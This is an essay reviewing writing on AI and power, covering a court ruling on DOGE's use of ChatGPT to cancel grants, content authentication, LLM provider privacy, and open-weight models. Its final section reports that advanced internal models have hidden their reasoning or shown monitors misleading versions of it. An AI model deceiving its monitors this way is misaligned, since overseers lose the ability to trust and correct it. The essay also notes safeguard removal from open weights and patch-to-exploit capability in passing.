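In May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled on a case in which officials had hardly reviewed an LLM's output. In early April 2025 the government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that, to choose them, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) entered descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

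ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an inclusive experience for visitors. It flagged a study of the plastics industry's influence on local policy with no explanation beyond "#DEI". It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, because the massacre affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the answers wholesale.

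In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The judge rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT had merely provided context, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results.

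In this case, officials approved poor output on a large scale, but the trapdoor doesn't describe it well. Stanley describes people who should check the output but become complacent, while these officials seem to have wanted roughly what ChatGPT gave them. One testified that it was right to cancel a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. More careful review under the same question would probably have saved the whaling museum but not that film.

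Stanley expects blame to fall on the individual worker, but in this ruling the court held the government responsible. The two DOGE employees were defendants only in their official capacities. An officer who signs a false police report is more exposed to personal blame, because a defence lawyer can question them about it in court.

### Whether review can be made to work

Ascher is more hopeful than Stanley. He argues that agencies can use LLMs responsibly if they train their staff in the models' weaknesses and limit the models to work that an accountable official can meaningfully check. That limit is sensible because some outputs are much easier to check than others. An officer can open a link in Policy Chat and read a paragraph in perhaps half a minute, but checking a police report properly means comparing it with the body camera recording, which could take longer than writing the report.

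Links therefore address much of Stanley's objection to Policy Chat, but not when the search misses an exception elsewhere in the manual. The case for training is weaker. In the consulting experiment, people given a short introduction to prompting GPT-4 did worse than those who used it without the introduction. Training that gave people practice finding errors might work better.

Audits don't depend on an officer staying alert during a shift. A department could check 200 randomly chosen Policy Chat answers against the manual each month and publish the error rate. Police reports are harder to audit. The digital rights group EFF found in 2025 that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a Draft One report came from the AI. A department that doesn't keep the original draft can't count the errors its officers corrected, so it can't tell whether their review works.

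### The case against content authentication

Viewers and editors have to check for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Software can look for signs of fakery, but the same software can also help someone remove them. Some large technology companies have therefore proposed marking authentic material instead. In *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm*, Gillmor and Stanley (2024) explain how this works and why they oppose it.

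A camera maker embeds a secret signing key in each camera and publishes a matching verification key. When someone takes a photo, the camera uses the secret key to calculate a signature, a very large number that depends on every bit of the file. Anyone can check the signature with the verification key, and changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. Editing software with its own key can add a signed record of changes, such as blurring a face.

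A digital signature proves that a particular key signed a file, but not that the scene was real. Someone could play a fake video on a high-resolution monitor and film the screen with an authenticated camera, which would sign the recording as usual. Gillmor and Stanley call this the "analog hole". An attacker could also extract a camera's secret key and sign anything with it, feed the camera a false GPS location, or trick editing software into signing a fake.

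Their other objection is about power. If signatures became standard, people might distrust any video without one. A newspaper editor would have little reason to trust a signature from an editing program that a teenager wrote at home, so in practice editors would trust signatures from companies like Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. Someone with an old phone might film police violence and find that nobody believes the footage. A witness might also want to hear the police account before releasing a video, but would lose that chance if the editing company gave the police a copy.

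Supporters can reply that a signature can help a newspaper confirm that a photo came from its own photographer's camera and see how someone edited it, even if it doesn't settle whether the picture is true. Filming a screen or extracting a key also takes effort, which would deter some fakers. This is a good case for voluntary use, but it weakens if platforms start treating unsigned material as suspect.

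Early adoption produced evidence for both sides. In 2025 Google built signing into the camera of its Pixel 10 phone, extending it beyond professional equipment. The same year, Nikon revoked the certificates for its new signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken. When *The Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social platforms that October, only YouTube disclosed anything about its origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. The technical weaknesses were real, but platforms were paying too little attention to signatures for a few companies to control what people believed.

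### Careless workers and careful viewers

Gillmor and Stanley expect people to cope with deepfakes mostly by judging the circumstances, such as who posted a video and whether anyone disputes it. Newspapers and courts still use photographs after decades of Photoshop. Gillmor and Stanley write that a fake recording of President Biden telling people not to vote may fool them the first time, but after that people will begin to adjust.

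This is hard to reconcile with the trapdoor. Asking who posted a video and what they stand to gain takes slow, deliberate thought, which Stanley thinks people often skip when they are busy. Someone scrolling through a feed may be no more careful than an officer on patrol. His example of lawyers adds to the difficulty, because they kept submitting hallucinated citations after the first cases had become notorious. Gillmor and Stanley also recommend public education for people who continue to fall for fakes, but Stanley doubts that telling workers to be careful will do much.

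The difference in setting explains part of this. A worker may have to approve dozens of outputs a day under pressure from an employer who chose the tool, and one missed error can do serious harm. A viewer usually doesn't have to decide anything on the spot. More importantly, the candidate depicted in a prominent deepfake will deny it and journalists will investigate, so many people can learn that it is fake without checking it themselves. Nobody has a similar reason to dispute a wrong answer from Policy Chat until someone gets hurt or complains.

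The hallucinated citations fit this explanation. The lawyers who submitted them failed to check them, but opposing lawyers and judges had reason to look the cases up. Stanley can therefore doubt that individuals will be vigilant in both settings and still expect the public to catch many fakes. He has less reason to be confident about a fake that circulates in a private group, where no opponent sees it, or a false claim that a real video is fake. Such false claims are especially serious for the witnesses he wants to protect, because a police department accused of abuse would have a strong motive to call real footage a deepfake.

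## Who controls language models and who sees users' data

Gillmor and Stanley feared that content authentication would let a few software companies decide whose footage people believe. In four posts in August and September 2025, Stanley wrote about the same kind of power over LLMs. He asked "Who will AI empower?" and considers that question far more urgent than whether the United States or China leads in AI, when a program will match human intelligence, or what the big technology companies are worth.

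### Tanks, muskets and reactors

Stanley draws on George Orwell, who suggested in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that weapons only a rich state can build, such as tanks, battleships and bombers, tend to favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones, such as muskets, rifles and hand grenades, give ordinary people a chance. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, Stanley thought it looked a lot like a tank, because only a few companies had the money, data and expertise to build such a model. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that LLMs would end up more like muskets.

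Stanley also draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, whom he summarizes as arguing that nuclear power inherently requires hierarchy, tight security and central control, while solar power suits democracy better because people can build it on a small scale. Winner is more careful in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, where he distinguishes technologies that require a political arrangement from those that are merely compatible with one. His clearest example of a requirement is the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command. On nuclear power, he worries that the risk of plutonium theft would create pressure for background checks, informers and wiretaps. He notes that advocates of solar power claim only that it is compatible with democracy.

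LLMs fit the weaker version of the claim because nothing about them requires a monopoly, though high costs could favour one. Stanley accepts that design and law can change the outcome. For instance, Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden texts, but a manufacturer can make a copier leave marks that identify the machine.

### What a few dominant providers could do

Stanley's worst case is that one or a handful of companies control the LLMs that everyone uses. This would be dangerous even if the models hardly improved. These companies could influence what people learn by choosing which biases to correct, which to leave and which to add. He compares this to a subtler version of China's "Great Firewall", which blocks websites.

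Stanley thinks a dominant LLM provider could also refuse to serve people, much as credit card companies already block payments to sexually oriented businesses and to journalists whom officials dislike. He expects such providers to keep their technical advances secret and to monitor their users. He adds that big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments.

Stanley's best evidence of filtering is DeepSeek, whose models avoided topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but he also writes that people discovered this quickly. Crude censorship is easy to expose when users can ask another model the same question. The subtle bias he fears most would be much harder to detect, and he doesn't measure it.

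### What providers can see

When people use an LLM that runs on a company's servers, the company can see their questions and whatever they upload. Stanley says this includes conversations with chatbots they use as therapists or friends. He also notes that many observers expect LLMs to become a huge source of advertising revenue.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, to see what the companies allowed themselves to do with this material. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had previously asked users to opt in, but announced in August 2025 that they would have to opt out instead. Four companies also appeared to train on children's chats.

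Anthropic kept chats for five years unless the user had opted out of training, which cut the period to 30 days. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if a human reviewer had seen them. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Business customers' data was usually exempt from training by default.

These findings concern written policies, which often say that a company "may" do something. Amazon's policies didn't mention training on chats at all, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. The study is therefore better evidence of what the companies reserved the right to do than of what they did. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) lists the team's recommendations, including a federal privacy law and training only on the chats of users who opt in.

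Police and prosecutors may want chats too. Stanley notes that one security centre had urged the Trump administration to work with AI companies on sharing "suspicious patterns of user behavior". The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* describes two cases from early 2026. In one, a federal judge let prosecutors use conversations a man accused of wire fraud had with Claude while preparing to talk to his lawyers. The judge reasoned that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude is not a lawyer. In the other, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a woman's messages to ChatGPT. Staff reviewed them, banned her account and considered telling the police, but found no evidence of imminent planning. Months later, according to the authorities, she committed a mass shooting in British Columbia.

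EFF wants AI companies to require a warrant before they hand over chats and to resist unlawful bulk demands. Stanley's main answer is local models, which run on the user's own device, so no provider receives the conversation and users don't have to trust a company's promises.

A local model that saved its conversations would not have helped the man accused of fraud, because federal agents got his chats by seizing his devices. In the Canadian case, a local model would have prevented OpenAI from seeing the messages. That is the privacy Stanley wants, but it would also have removed any chance of a warning.

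Gillmor also argues for local models in his ACLU post on secure messaging. Meta says that it can run AI on WhatsApp messages in a protected part of its servers that even Meta can't read. Gillmor replies that researchers have extracted secret keys from similar hardware and that Meta has physical access to its own machines. He adds that if one member of a group pastes the messages into ChatGPT, everyone else's words go to OpenAI, so a local model protects a group only if all its members use one. On his own site, where he writes as dkg, he doubts that people should want even a perfectly private AI in their chats, since it could summarise a friend's message misleadingly.

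### The cost of training

Stanley proposes three tests of whether LLMs will spread power or concentrate it: how much it costs to train a good one, whether people can run it themselves, and how openly developers share their work.

Stanley writes that GPT-4 reportedly took more than $100 million and 25,000 graphics cards to train. In 2023 it seemed that each better model would need vastly more computing power. By August 2025 he thought the gains from ever larger pre-training runs had levelled off. One expert he quotes said that GPT-4.5 took about 100 times as much computation as GPT-4 and was only slightly better for ordinary users. Stanley thought GPT-5, released that month, confirmed the trend.

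Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, support Stanley's view that progress had slowed but contradict his belief that GPT-5 continued the slow period. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 126, and the November 2024 version of its successor, GPT-4o, scored 129, a small gain for 20 months. But GPT-5 scored 150 nine months later, and GPT-5.5 reached 158 in April 2026.

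But his claim was about pre-training, and he said developers were putting more resources into later stages. One of those is reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for passing tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, names it as one of the techniques behind recent rapid gains. Stanley identified where progress might come from but underestimated how much there would be. Since then, an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

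Competing at the top has become far more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This includes running models for customers as well as training them, but Stanley had warned that running costs could also favour big companies. For example, a model compares every token in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation for this step.

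Catching up now takes much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scored 148, 22 points more than GPT-4 and close to GPT-5. These estimates leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they fit Stanley's view that the ability to train a good model is spreading. However, it has spread to well-funded companies and hardly at all to amateurs.

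Using a model is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. This 750-fold fall is an unusually favourable example, since the average rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Both estimates support Stanley's hope that more people would get access to capable models. But cheaper cloud models don't give users more privacy, since users still send them the same private documents.

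### Running a model at home

Memory largely determines whether a model fits on a home computer. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) needs 28 GB of memory if each is stored in 32 bits, or four bytes. At 8 bits each, it needs 7 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Stanley explains that this reduction in precision, called quantization, often harms a model's answers surprisingly little.

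He describes two other ways to make models more efficient. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a large model's probabilities for the next token, without processing all the original text. In a "mixture of experts", the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token.

The last method helps home users less than Stanley implies. The next token may need a different set of parameters, so the computer has to keep all of them in fast memory. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 671 GB, even though only 37 GB are in use at a time. A data centre can share that memory among thousands of customers and benefit fully from the reduced computation, but someone with a 16 GB laptop can't load the model.

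Smaller models have nonetheless improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. This strongly supports Stanley, but these measures mostly involve answering single questions, and a model that does well on them may still struggle with a task that takes hours.

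People may also not bother to run models themselves. Stanley quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, as saying that "people don't want to run their own servers". Anyone can set up an email server, but most people use Gmail or one of a few similar services. Stanley gives no figures on how many people run local models. He values the option as an escape for those who need it, even if few people use it.

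Stanley hoped that slower progress in the most advanced models would help local models compete, since users have little reason to prefer the cloud if they can't tell the difference. Users can still tell the difference on difficult work, but the abilities that leading models had a year ago may be enough to summarise a letter or search a folder of personal emails.

### How open the models are

Developers can publish some parts of a model and keep others secret. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A fully open model comes with enough data, code and documentation for other researchers to repeat the training. Stanley prefers full openness because it gives outsiders the best chance of finding bias, censorship or security traps.

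People can already change a model whose weights are open. The search company Perplexity, for example, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove the Chinese government's censorship. Stanley is unsure how thoroughly retraining can remove censorship. Teaching a model to discuss a topic it was trained to avoid may be fairly easy, but if the developer removed the topic from the original training text, the model may contain little information about it to recover.

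In February 2025 an expert asked his readers how long an open model would take to reproduce the best closed one, and their average guess was 16 months. Open-weight models have caught up faster than that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

The choice of test affects these numbers. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, not long before Stanley was writing. His forecast that open models would stay close has held up, but they have not continued to catch up.

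### Models the public can't use

These comparisons all leave out unreleased models. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do, the best open model could be a few months behind the best product on sale but much further behind the best model in existence.

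Stanley wrote that a breakthrough was unlikely to stay "in the exclusive secret possession" of one organisation for long. He expected secrecy to fail mainly because ideas would leak, since researchers like to publish and often change jobs. Nothing so far refutes his prediction, because at least two companies have such models and the reports are recent. But he gave less attention to the possibility that rivals would know what to build and lack the billions of dollars to build it.

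Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order.

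The department later allowed access for specific trusted partners, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable. Still, customers lost a product overnight because of an order they couldn't read. Stanley warned about this kind of exclusion, though he expected it mainly from companies. The episode is also a good argument for local models, since nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. But a developer that needs a licence to let a foreigner use its model could hardly put the weights online, so such controls also make the strongest models less likely ever to be open.

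### Objections to openness as the answer

Some economists doubt that openness would do much to reduce the big companies' control. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, argue that knowledge about AI will spread but that a few firms will control what others need to use it, such as computing power, private data and feedback from millions of users. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, give the example of Android, whose code is open although Google keeps significant control over it. They add that anyone who builds on Meta's Llama inherits the choices Meta made in training it.

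Stanley partly answers this. He discusses exclusive data and the convenience of big services, and asks policymakers to support open research. He doesn't say how much support open research would need to compete with a company that spends $10 billion a quarter. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope might be a "rogue" giant that chose openness for its own reasons, and they had Meta in mind. But Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service.

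Slater and Masiello's more hopeful point is that many users may need only a model that is good enough. In that case, Stanley's argument still holds even if the largest companies always have the best model.

Misuse is a more serious gap in the series. Users can remove the safeguards from open weights, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same ability to test their own software, but they then have to get the fix to all users in time.

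Stanley doesn't discuss whether LLMs pose a catastrophic risk that would call for intense security, although both of his analogies raise the question. He writes that solar power suits democracy partly because it poses no such risk. His other analogy comes from Orwell, who thought that an atom bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might equally have "plunged us back into barbarism".

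Cheap models also make surveillance cheaper, as Stanley argued in his earlier posts. If the cost of analysing one camera's video, $876 a year in early 2025, fell 13-fold, as benchmark prices do in a year, it would be about $67. A landlord with a local model could analyse footage from every hallway, and no provider would know or be able to refuse. Stanley doesn't address this conflict in his series on power, but he calls elsewhere for privacy laws, which are an answer because they can bind the landlord wherever the model runs.

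Researchers who fear losing control of AI disagree with him in a different way. Mills quotes one who expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". She also reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. If this gets worse, a model's capabilities will matter as much as who owns it, because the owner may not be able to control it either.

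Stanley dismisses much talk of human-level AI as "speculative musings". He says the technology's effect on the distribution of power will matter more if it improves rapidly, but he assumes throughout that whoever owns a model controls it. His argument for outside testing also applies, perhaps even more strongly, to models that companies keep to themselves. But publishing the weights of those models would be a reckless way to get them tested if their developers can't contain them. Independent inspectors inside the companies could do some of the testing without a release, but the series doesn't consider that option.
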